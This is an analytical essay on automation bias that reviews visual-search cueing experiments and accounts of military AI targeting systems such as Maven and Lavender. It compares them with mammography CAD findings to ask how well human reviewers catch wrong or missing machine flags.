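A few participants in the studies below were soldiers or officer cadets, but most were students, university staff, online workers or other members of the public. None of the studies tested professional imagery analysts, whose work is closest to a screening radiologist's, and experiments with them seem to be rare.

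### A nuclear device beside a tank

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) describes an experiment for the US Army with 16 people. Eight were graduate students or staff at the University of Illinois, and eight were Army personnel, most of whom worked with the university's officer training programme.

Each participant sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected on the walls, wearing glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display. In each trial they had to find a hidden tank, soldier or land mine and report its direction while monitoring a gauge. A cue, which was never wrong, marked every tank and half of the mines but none of the soldiers. It was an arrow that pointed towards the target and turned into a frame once the target came into view.

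In one trial in ten, the scene also contained an uncued nuclear device close to a tank or a soldier. The researchers told participants that finding it took priority over the other targets, and made it stand out more from the terrain.

Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They found the nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53% of the time when it was near a cued tank, a statistically significant difference.

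The cues, which were arrows, greatly shortened the search for tanks and mines in a task where finding a target took roughly 5 to 15 seconds. But they made no significant difference to the share of mines that people found, which was high with or without the cues.

Some of the extra misses may have occurred because each trial ended as soon as the participant reported one object. Participants who followed an arrow straight to a tank therefore finished early, while those looking for an uncued soldier searched longer and had more time to come across the device. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the researchers had placed the devices where a participant's view was likely to sweep over them on the way to the other target. But cues do shorten the search, and Drew's observers also looked at less of the image when they had prompts.

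The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the cued object was always a tank and the uncued one always a soldier, and a tank may be quicker to spot even without an arrow. Land mines would have made a better test, since half of them had cues, but the nuclear device never appeared with a mine.

The result resembles the mammography finding that readers miss more unprompted cancers, but it supports only part of the explanation, that cues can cut a search short or draw attention away from other things. It doesn't show whether people see a target and then dismiss it because it has no cue, since the nuclear devices were never cued.

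Army personnel and civilians showed the same pattern in nearly all of the results, although the Army personnel better remembered where the targets had been. With only eight people in each group, the study cannot rule out a fairly large difference, but it found no sign that military experience made people less likely to miss the device.

### Cues that are sometimes wrong

A cue that is always right is unrealistic, so the Illinois group then varied the cues' reliability. In *Display Signaling in Augmented Reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001), 16 military personnel flew a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. Some targets had cues, which were right either every time or 75% of the time.

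In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, a dissertation from the same line of research, Yeh (2000) reports that cues again helped people find expected targets and drew their attention away from unexpected ones. But participants found the unexpected targets more often when the cues were only partly reliable. This may be because people who have noticed a wrong cue keep looking around after they follow the next one.

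A low rate of missed uncued targets doesn't prove that a system is good, since people may be finding those targets because the cues are too poor to rely on. Less reliable cues are also less useful for the targets they mark, because people either spend longer checking each cue or follow it to the wrong place.

In Zheng's study of mammography prompts, by contrast, radiologists missed more unprompted cancers when the prompts were less accurate. This may be because the less accurate conditions could include many more false prompts, which take up attention that the reader could have spent on the rest of the image. Zheng's study had seven radiologists, and the two studies used different tasks, so together they provide too little evidence to settle on a general rule about whether less reliable cues make people more careful.

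The way a display presents its cues can cause misses too. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared a helmet-mounted display, which adds clutter by putting cues directly over the scene, with a handheld one, which makes the user keep looking down. *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) summarises this series of studies as showing that cues worked better on the helmet display, but that the overlaid symbols made small uncued targets harder to detect. The harm from clutter was smaller than the benefit. An analyst at a desk already has the image and the marks on one screen, so they wouldn't gain from not having to look down, though marks could still clutter the image.

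Warden and colleagues also measured how much time a cue can save. They asked 25 students, university staff and others to find objects made from toy bricks in a real room, and analysed the results from 24 of them. Without a cue, participants took 10.2 seconds on average and made errors in 18.8% of trials. With an arrow pointing to the object, they took 4.9 seconds and made errors in 7.3%. A picture of the object reduced the time only to 9.2 seconds, so most of the benefit came from knowing where to look.

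These figures are close to a best case, because the arrow was never wrong and the room always contained the target. In a second study, *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), Warden's group had 56 people search a room of 48 objects and gave some of them cues that were wrong in 17% of trials. The type of cue that helped most when it was right was also the one people most often followed blindly when it was wrong.

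In US mammography, by contrast, readers dismissed almost every false prompt. People in Warden's second study had much better reason to follow the cues, which were right about five times in six, while early CAD prompts were nearly always wrong. The accuracy of the cues probably explains the contrast at least as much as any difference between radiologists and other people.

### Tanks without marks and houses with them

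A study of tank detection produced almost the opposite of the mammography pattern. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (2018), Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues asked 83 undergraduates and 57 online workers to click on every tank in 54 computer-generated grassland scenes, in which icons marked possible tanks.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of system. One left some tanks unmarked but never marked anything else. The other marked every tank but also some houses. Each participant worked with six versions of their assigned system, whose accuracy ranged from 25% to 100%, and also completed a set of scenes with no marks.

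People whose system left some tanks unmarked compensated by searching for longer, and missed no more tanks than they did without marks, even when the system marked only a quarter of the tanks. People whose system mistakenly marked houses missed more tanks than they did without marks, even when the system made relatively few errors. They also clicked on more houses, and spent less time on each scene as the false marks increased. Overall, this second group was more than four times as likely to miss a tank as the first.

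In the Nottingham study, by contrast, readers did much worse on the cancers the AI had missed, while its false marks seemed to do little harm. The participants' expectations could explain much of the difference. Monfort's participants had practised with a system that was right only a quarter of the time, and they knew some systems would be worse than others. A scene could contain up to eight tanks, all in the open. The participants had good reason to keep looking for unmarked tanks, whereas screening readers rarely expect to find a cancer.

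The two groups also searched for different numbers of tanks. The researchers kept the combined number of tanks and marked houses at 36 for every nine scenes, so each false mark replaced a tank. The table shows the least accurate version of each system.

| Per nine scenes, at 25% accuracy | System that misses tanks | System that marks houses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks | 36 | 9 |
| Marked tanks | 9 | 9 |
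| Unmarked tanks | 27 | 0 |
| Marked houses | 0 | 27 |

As the second system got worse, tanks also became a quarter as common. That alone could have led people to miss a larger share of them, as in Wolfe's experiments, so the false marks may not be the only cause.

The results for the first system have a different weakness, because Monfort and colleagues report misses for all tanks together. This could hide a drop in detection of the unmarked ones, just as averages over all cancers did in Taylor's trial. In the 85% block, the system marked 30 tanks and left six unmarked. Suppose people find 90% of tanks unaided and 98% of those the system marks (invented figures). The eight-point gain on the 30 marked tanks would offset a 40-point fall on the six unmarked ones, leaving the average at 90%.

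At 25% accuracy, where 27 tanks were unmarked, the average could hide only a fall of less than three points. The study is therefore good evidence that people can compensate for a system they know to be poor. It is much weaker evidence about a system that marks most targets and misses a few, the case that matters for current AI.

False marks did the most harm when tanks were far away and hard to tell from other objects. This fits the results for brain scans, where inexperienced readers could not confidently dismiss a false aneurysm mark. Monfort and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), who found that an unreliable aid affected performance only when the task was difficult. When a target is easy to identify, people can see what is there without the aid, so the aid has little effect.

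Participants didn't seem to notice how differently the two kinds of error affected them. They rated the two systems as about equally trustworthy, and they didn't trust either system more than themselves at any level of accuracy. People's stated trust in a system is a poor guide to how it affects their performance.

### Soldiers guarding a checkpoint

The best recent experiment with serving soldiers found no clear harm from cues, but it wasn't a demanding test. Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, analysed results from 40 active-duty US soldiers, all men, who guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. In each trial, a figure in uniform walked towards them among civilians, and they had to use his camouflage pattern to decide whether he was friend or enemy. They also had to report any civilian who appeared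 in the window of a nearby building.

Each soldier did the task three times: once without cues, once with yellow boxes around possible targets, and once with a soft yellow glow instead of the boxes. The system always highlighted the approaching figure. It also wrongly highlighted about a third of the civilians in the street, so three or four of them were usually highlighted at once.

The soldiers reported 87.5% of the civilians in the windows, and the highlights did not clearly change that figure. Gardony's group had been concerned that they might, and cited research on CAD as one reason.

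But the civilian appeared in about 80% of trials, always in one of four windows, and kept moving slightly to attract attention. Yeh's nuclear device appeared in only 10% of trials. Drew's experiment found a larger effect with rare targets, so a target that appears in most trials is among the least likely to reveal a problem.

The highlights didn't help much either. The soldiers noticed the approaching figure no sooner with a highlight than without one, probably because he could appear in only four places. If a cue doesn't change where people look, it probably won't make them miss things elsewhere.

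The only sign that highlighting might make soldiers miss civilians came from the soft glow. In half of the trials, the civilian appeared only while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure. With the soft glow, soldiers reported 81% of these civilians, compared with 90% of those who appeared regardless of where the soldier was looking. Trials with boxes or without highlights showed no clear gap of this kind. Gardony's group treats the result as tentative, and several soldiers said that the glow hurt their eyes, so that particular design may have caused the gap.

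The highlights also made no clear difference to mistakes about who was an enemy. Soldiers misidentified 31% of friendly figures and 15% of enemy ones, mostly when the camouflage was a nearly even blend of the two patterns. A highlight showed only where a figure was, so the lack of a clear effect isn't surprising. The experiment didn't test a system that labelled figures as enemies, which would be closer to the AI ratings that swayed radiologists.

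### Wrong advice to West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested advice of that kind on 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army officer academy. The cadets identified aircraft as friendly or enemy, then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from a 2022 survey in nine countries. After adjustment for differences between the groups, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public made little distinction. This suggests that the cadets' reliance was better calibrated, but they were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice aircraft right compared with 52% for the public. The public did barely better than guessing,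 so they had less reason to stick to their own answers. The survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes, with at most ten seconds for each aircraft, which is far from operational review. It also couldn't test omission errors, because participants never had to find a target that the AI had failed to mention.

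## How analysts review targets nominated by software

Armies publish little about how their analysts check target nominations, an algorithm's proposals that a person, object or place is a military target. Most public information concerns the Maven Smart System, which the United States used in its 2026 war against Iran, and Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used in Gaza. Information about Maven comes mainly from officials, contractors, and the researchers and journalists who interviewed them. Information about the Israeli systems comes largely from anonymous soldiers, and the Israeli military disputes much of it.

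### Yellow boxes

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since. The system shows drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data on a single map.

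Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. Once a user selects a target, the software ranks the available weapons by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike from the same screen. Large language models let analysts ask questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

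*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. Analysts review the images that the software highlights, decision-makers choose among the targets, firing units carry out the strikes, and analysts then examine the damage. The checks after the analysts' first review add little if the people making them see only the analyst's conclusion and not the image. The public descriptions don't make clear which they see.

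CSIS states that the system can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour, but gives no accuracy measurements to support this. One officer gave a less reassuring account to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on Maven is reviewed in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). The officer recalled agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer might have been rubber-stamping, or the boxes might have been around tanks in open fields that anyone could confirm in a second. We can't tell which without knowing how many of the accepted detections were wrong.

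### How accurate the boxes are

The published accuracy figures are old and hard to compare. Manson reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% for an early algorithm after a week of combat trials. Both figures could be true if they measure different things. For example, if a video shows 100 vehicles and the software marks 80 of them along with 90 rocks and sheds, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 53% of its marks are wrong.

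In later tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to press reports. The software did worse outside the desert settings that dominated its training data. These figures predate the Iran war, and the software has probably improved since.

Even a current version of this comparison wouldn't show how well analysts do when they use Maven. If they search the whole image and also check the boxes, they could beat 84%, because the software sometimes detects things that people miss. During one early raid, according to Kraus, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But if analysts look only at the boxes, they can find no more than the 60% that the software marked.

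Soldiers do notice some failures. Probasco reports that they saw an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. There is no public information on how long they took to notice or how many objects the software missed in the meantime.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The most widely repeated claim about Maven, that it lets about 20 people do the work of 2,000, comes from the same exercises. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran part of Maven, said that the smaller team had matched and even exceeded the older one, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the work at the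 Corps, gave a more modest figure, saying that the system let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya, which cites The Economist.

The two figures may refer to different tasks, and neither measures mistakes. Kahn and colleagues describe the exercise result as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco compares staff numbers and gives no error rates. The exercises used simulations and practice targets, and a real enemy would try harder to hide.

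A smaller staff can still give targets as much scrutiny, since much of the old work was clerical. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Those figures are surely rough, but if software had removed all of the gathering and none of the analysis, a staff of 2,000 would shrink to 60. A staff of 20 would have to do less analysis or do it three times as fast.

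Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually accept or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less time for each decision. If a cell of 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per target. If two people had to check each target, each would have 36 seconds.

### The war against Iran

The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, and CSIS credits Maven with helping. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity. That averages a little over 300 a day. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could handle far more, about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them.

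According to a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has confirmed that it uses AI and said that humans make the final decisions to strike. It is much less clear how they make those decisions. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes Maven's exact role in the war as unclear, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance to Al-Monitor (2026). Manson told GZERO that the process is now so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check its output. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, told The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that commanders face more pressure to produce targets quickly.

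The number of strikes alone can't show how long each review took. Planners can approve targets weeks before a war begins, and the military has not said how many people reviewed them or how many nominations they turned down.

The worst known error of the campaign came on its first day, when a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that more than 170 people died, most of them students. It cites a New York Times report that an investigation, still under way in May, had found the United States responsible. According to AI Directory, the Washington Post reported that the site was on a US target list.

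No one has confirmed whether Maven nominated the school. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* argues that it must have been involved, because officials would otherwise have denied it. The lack of a denial is weak evidence, since the Pentagon has also declined to discuss Maven's performance in general. The reported findings don't show what human reviewers checked, or whether they checked the site at all.

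The target list matters because an error could have entered it without AI. If the list wrongly described the school as a military building, a reviewer who only confirmed that the building in the image matched the entry would have missed the error. To catch it, someone would have had to check what the building was being used for at the time.

People also make such errors without AI. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and Maven played no part in it, according to Kraus. One member of the Maven team claimed that better AI on the drone's camera feed would have saved them, but nobody has tested that claim. A count of errors in AI-assisted strikes would mean little without a comparable count for strikes without AI.

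### Twenty seconds for Lavender

Israel's Gospel system proposes places as targets, such as tunnels, rocket sites and buildings that militants are said to use, while its Lavender system proposes people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the first detailed account of Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and used AI to generate targets.

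The officers said the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said that for suspected junior militants, the only required check was whether the target was a man. The officer did this by listening to the target's voice, which took about 20 seconds.

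According to these officers, the army allowed this about two weeks into the war, after staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were not affiliated with Hamas.

The sample was large enough to give a fairly precise figure for the people it covered. With 300 people, for example, the margin of error would be between three and four percentage points. The bigger problem is that the sample may not represent the people Lavender marked later. The same officer said that on days with too few targets they lowered the score required for a strike, which would normally bring in more people who were not militants. At times the software marked police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that the training data had included civil defence workers, under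 a loose definition of "Hamas operative".

Checking the target's sex would reveal the error if a woman was using a phone that had belonged to a militant, but not if the militant's son or brother was using it. The officer said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

The number of targets doesn't seem to have forced this officer to keep reviews short. The officer reported doing "dozens" of these checks a day, and 50 checks at 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes. Checking the raw intelligence on all 50 would have taken far longer, but the officers said that nobody required it. If the account is right, reviews were short mainly because commanders had decided to accept the error rate, rather than because reviewers had gradually come to trust the software too much, so training reviewers to be more sceptical would not fix the problem.

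### What the military denies

The Israeli military rejected the account. In a statement printed in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

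Other evidence supports the claim that Lavender scored people. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. In December 2024 The Washington Post reported that three people familiar with the systems had described Lavender's scores. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the military acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools to produce targets quickly.

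The military's denial is harder to assess on the question of review, because it describes what the rules require, and that description could be true even if some units ignored the rules. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, points out that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure.

The Post's sources described more varied reviews, with analysts spending between three minutes and five hours vetting recommendations from Gospel and Lavender. At the start of the war, the military cut the requirement for confirming a Lavender prediction from two pieces of intelligence from human sources to one. One soldier said some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. Another source said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male.

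Kahn and colleagues go too far when they cite this investigation to call the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". The Post's findings are good evidence that not every review took seconds, but they also support Abraham's claim that some targets got almost no review. Abraham's figure of 20 seconds applied to suspected junior militants early in the war, while the Post's range covers both systems and probably more senior targets. Neither account shows how many targets got each kind of review.

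Elliott tried to estimate from the pace of the bombing how thoroughly targets were reviewed. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty at any time. He considered it implausible that so few could review the targets diligently. By his own figures, though, each lawyer would have had almost 17 minutes per target, and he accepts that some targets were already known sites. This was also before the army's reported decision to rely on Lavender.

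Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied to Elliott that lawyers don't have to review every target, and that unnamed sources deserve more caution than Elliott gave them. The second point is fair, though soldiers who discuss these systems without permission risk prosecution. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

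### What a reviewer can check

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. This is true of review, because what a person can check depends on what the software nominated. The table divides nominations into three kinds.

| The software nominates | Example | A reviewer could independently check | Harder to establish |
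| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An object in an image | Maven boxes a vehicle | The image itself, a newer image or another sensor | Whether it is a decoy, and who is using it |
| A person scored on behaviour | Lavender marks a man as a likely militant | Reports from human sources, and who is using the phone | Whether he is a member, if the definition is vague |
| A place linked to a person | Software links a marked man to a house | Live video, or a phone call to the house | Whether he is still there at the time of the strike |

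Objects are usually the easiest to check, since a trained analyst can see whether a box surrounds a tank. But the software nominates some targets based on image patterns that people can't easily see. The Post describes Gospel finding tiny changes across years of satellite images that suggested a buried rocket launcher. An analyst shown only the latest image might see no sign of the launcher.

When software scores a person, the reviewer can easily mistake the evidence behind the score for independent confirmation. Lavender reportedly raised a man's score if he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed phones. A reviewer who finds the WhatsApp group in his file has learned why the score is high, but has no new reason to believe it. Independent evidence has to come from data the software didn't use. Even a captured list of Hamas members may not be independent, because the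 Post's sources said that being named in Hamas files also raised the score.

The old rule requiring two human sources would have provided such evidence if the sources were independent. Senior commanders had less chance to notice when it was missing. According to the Post, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person.

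Linking a person to a place adds another chance of error. Abraham's sources described software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, that tracked marked people and alerted an officer when they seemed to have entered their homes. Suppose Lavender is correct for 90% of people and the tracking is correct for 90% of homes (the second figure is invented). If the errors are unrelated, both are correct only 81% of the time. The information also goes out of date quickly. The sources said that on several occasions a strike destroyed a house when the target wasn't there.

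Confirming a person's location does not confirm that the person is an active militant. The Post reports that soldiers matched photographs of people in their homes to faces in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had checked whether these people were still active militants.

A reviewer also has to judge who else is in the building, and software estimated this too. One soldier told the Post that his unit divided the number of phones in a district by the number of people thought to live there. A building got a green light if the estimated occupancy was 25% or less. If 500 of a district's 1,000 residents were still there but only 250 of them had working phones, the software would estimate 25% occupancy and show green, although the true figure was 50%. Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that power cuts and damage to the phone network in Gaza made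 such data less reliable. The soldier said that calling residents would have been more accurate but much slower.

### No published rejection rates

No military appears to have published how often its reviewers reject targets nominated by software, or how often they catch the wrong ones. Elliott reports that Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, has said that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets the software proposes, but Mimran gave no rate. Cox described reviewing thousands of target files as a military lawyer, and said that he very often found problems others would have missed and several times prevented a strike that would have killed civilians. This suggests that careful review can work, but it is one person's recollection, and Cox did not say that software had nominated those targets.

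A rejection rate alone would not show whether reviewers catch the software's errors. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 100. They may have caught every error, or they may have rejected targets at random, in which case about 90 of the 900 approved targets would still be wrong. The rejection rate is 10% either way. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether each nomination was correct, including the rejected ones. An inspection after a strike can show whether the bomb hit the right building, but often not whether the man inside was a militant.

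The exercises that produced Maven's staffing figure avoid much of this difficulty, because the organisers know where the practice targets are. The Army could use these exercises to count how many wrong nominations reviewers approve and how many targets reviewers miss when the software does not mark them. It has not published any such counts.

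## Which findings carry over from mammograms to targets

Until a military publishes such counts, anyone who wants to know how well people catch a machine's wrong targets has to reason from fields that record these errors, such as mammography. Mammogram readers miss more cancers when the software leaves them unmarked, and this finding probably carries over to military targets, at least in part. Readers also dismiss nearly all of the software's false prompts, but that finding probably doesn't carry over. Radiologists had good reason to dismiss prompts because most were false, and analysts whose software is usually right don't have that reason.

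### How the two tasks differ

The last column of the table gives the effect of each difference on those two findings.

| | Breast screening | Target review | Effect on the inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the person sees | The whole image | Sometimes only what the software nominated | Strengthens the worry about unmarked items |
| How often a flag is right | About 1 early CAD prompt in 400 | About 9 in 10, if the reported check of Lavender is right | Reverses the reassurance about false flags |
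| The mistake that is hard to undo | Clearing a woman who has cancer | Approving a wrong target | Makes false flags the greater danger, though high stakes may make people more careful |
| Tests before any harm | More X-rays, ultrasound, biopsy | Vary, and reportedly almost none in some cases | Weakens the reassurance |
| Time per case | Roughly 15 to 85 seconds | 20 seconds to five hours, in accounts from Gaza | Depends on where the evidence is |
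| Feedback | Biopsy results and cancer registries | Often none | Strengthens the worry |
| Deception | None | Decoys, camouflage | Strengthens the worry and weakens the reassurance |
| Pressure for volume | To read quickly | To approve more targets | Weakens the reassurance |

A radiologist sees the whole mammogram, so she can still find a cancer that the software missed, as the Nottingham readers sometimes did. An analyst who receives only a list of nominations will find none of the targets the software left out, however alert he is. Evidence from mammography therefore understates the problem of missed targets for such an analyst. An analyst who also searches the full drone image is in much the same position as a radiologist.

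An analyst judging a nomination may be better off than a radiologist, because the analyst can often check another sensor or a report from a human source, while readers in the CAD studies had little besides the films and the prompts. This difference ought to weaken the inference from mammograms to targets, but people don't always use the other evidence they have. Alberdi and colleagues describe simulated flight tasks in which experimenters told participants that an automated aid sometimes made mistakes and that all the other instruments were completely reliable. Many participants still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it.

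The mistake that is hard to undo is a missed cancer in mammography but a wrongful approval in targeting. A false recall causes a woman some anxious days and perhaps a biopsy, while a missed cancer may kill her. A target that an analyst wrongly rejects will often still be there the next day, though it may fire a rocket in the meantime. A person whom an analyst wrongly approves as a target may be dead within the hour. A doubtful radiologist should therefore lean towards recalling the woman, and a doubtful analyst towards rejecting the target. CAD's false prompts pushed readers towards unnecessary recalls, the less harmful mistake in mammography, whereas a false nomination pushes an analyst towards a wrongful approval, the more harmful mistake in targeting.

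High stakes might also make analysts more careful than radiologists. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, offers some support for this. It reports that people in flight simulators showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But it is hard to hold reviewers responsible for accuracy if nobody finds out who was right. Analysts often get no feedback, not even the slow and patchy kind that radiologists get.

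Further tests also follow a radiologist's decision to recall a woman. Most of the women she recalls don't have cancer, and the tests usually establish that before anyone treats them. Screening can tolerate so many false alarms because a biopsy provides a different kind of evidence from an X-ray. A military lawyer or commander who reads the same file as the analyst is more like a second radiologist reading the same X-ray. Second readers do help, but no doctor would treat a woman for cancer based only on two readings of her X-ray. A second person may help even less when both people are monitoring the same automated system. In another flight-simulator study that *Check the box!* describes, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

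Time per case differs less between mammography and targeting than one might expect. The Swedish estimate of 50 mammograms an hour allows 72 seconds for each, and a cell of 20 people handling 1,000 targets an hour would have the same time per target. A radiologist can work at that speed because most of the evidence she needs is in the image, and she can order more tests if she is unsure. An analyst checking a box around a tank in open desert may be able to work that fast too. But nobody can establish in 72 seconds whether a man belongs to an armed group unless someone else has already done the work. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that a military which deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot legally use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

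An enemy, unlike a tumour, can learn what the software looks for and cause both kinds of error on purpose, using decoys to attract false flags and camouflage to prevent correct ones. Even without an enemy, CAD and its readers tended to fail on the same cancers. A good decoy makes this overlap worse because it fools anyone who looks at the picture, so a reviewer needs some other kind of evidence to catch it. Software may also do worse in a war than in an exercise once the enemy has adapted, an effect that has no counterpart in the mammography studies.

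Radiologists and analysts both face pressure to work fast, but analysts can also face pressure to approve targets. One officer said the army lowered its standard for Lavender's targets when it ran short of them, whereas clinics don't lower theirs to find more cancers. US radiologists did have a reason to favour recall, since a missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit, and recalls rose in the 2007 and 2011 studies even though readers rejected almost every prompt. If prompts that were nearly always wrong could raise recalls, flags that are usually right could have a much larger effect on people under pressure to approve them.

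### Missing flags and false flags

People who worry about AI targeting mostly fear that a reviewer will approve a wrong target. The best mammography evidence concerns a different error, in which the reader misses a cancer because the software did not mark it. Radiologists in US clinics and in the Nottingham study rejected most false flags. A defender of military AI could fairly cite this as evidence that trained people reject bad flags.

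Radiologists dismissed prompts mostly because prompts were usually false. If one prompt in 400 marks a cancer, a reader who dismisses every prompt without looking is right 99.75% of the time. An analyst who approves every nomination without looking is right 90% of the time if nine in ten are correct. The same habit of expecting the usual answer makes the radiologist look sceptical and the analyst look gullible, so the radiologists' record tells us little about how well analysts would resist a wrong nomination.

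False prompts affected radiologists too. Alberdi and colleagues analysed the readers' forms from Taylor's trial and found that false prompts made readers more likely to classify a harmless feature as cancer. This effect outweighed the help that correct prompts gave in classifying real cancers. In the 2017 experiments by Kunar and colleagues, where untrained people looked for rare cancers, incorrect prompts increased false alarms as well as misses.

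Heart tracings offer a closer medical parallel, because a computer suggests a diagnosis and a wrong one can lead directly to treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. The clinicians caught most of the errors, but missing a quarter would be a poor result for a final check before a strike.

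The finding about missing flags also bears on civilian deaths. Suppose the software correctly boxes a rocket launcher but doesn't mark the family sheltering behind the next wall. The strike may be unlawful even though the target is correct. Like a cancer the software didn't flag, the family may be overlooked by the reviewer because the box has drawn attention elsewhere or because nothing on the screen suggests a problem.

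The military experiments give this mixed support. Yeh's participants often missed a nuclear device near a cued tank, but the US soldiers at the virtual checkpoint reported about as many civilians in windows with highlights as without them.

A reviewer of targets may also have less reason than a radiologist to be reassured by the lack of a warning. CAD searched every film for cancer, so a film without prompts was less likely to contain one. Software that looks for launchers may not look for civilians at all. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that civilians are in a building. If the software flagged 80% of buildings with civilians inside and no others, the absence of a flag would lower the chance to about 5%. If the software wasn't designed to look for civilians, the chance would still be 20%, but the analyst would see no warning in either case.

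Nominations are also more like the ratings that current AI gives to whole mammograms than like CAD prompts. A nomination comes with a conclusion, as a BI-RADS category does, while a prompt just marks a spot for the reader to check. The experiments with wrong ratings, such as Dratsch's and Pesapane's, were much less reassuring than those with false prompts, because the wrong ratings swayed even experienced radiologists.

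The figures from these experiments can't be used to predict error rates in targeting. Most of the wrong ratings were plausible and sometimes only one category off, which makes them harder to reject than a box around a rock. They may be easier to reject than a wrong score for a person, since the radiologist could look at the image. The West Point cadets, who could compare each aircraft with a guide, followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time. How often people accept a wrong conclusion seems to depend a great deal on whether they can check it themselves.

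An unmarked cancer and a wrong nomination may be alike in that the machine supports the answer the reviewer already expects. A screening reader expects a healthy woman and the software has marked nothing, while an analyst expects a real target and the software has nominated one. To catch the error, each has to find a reason to reject an answer that is both likely and supported by the machine. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, which would fit this account.

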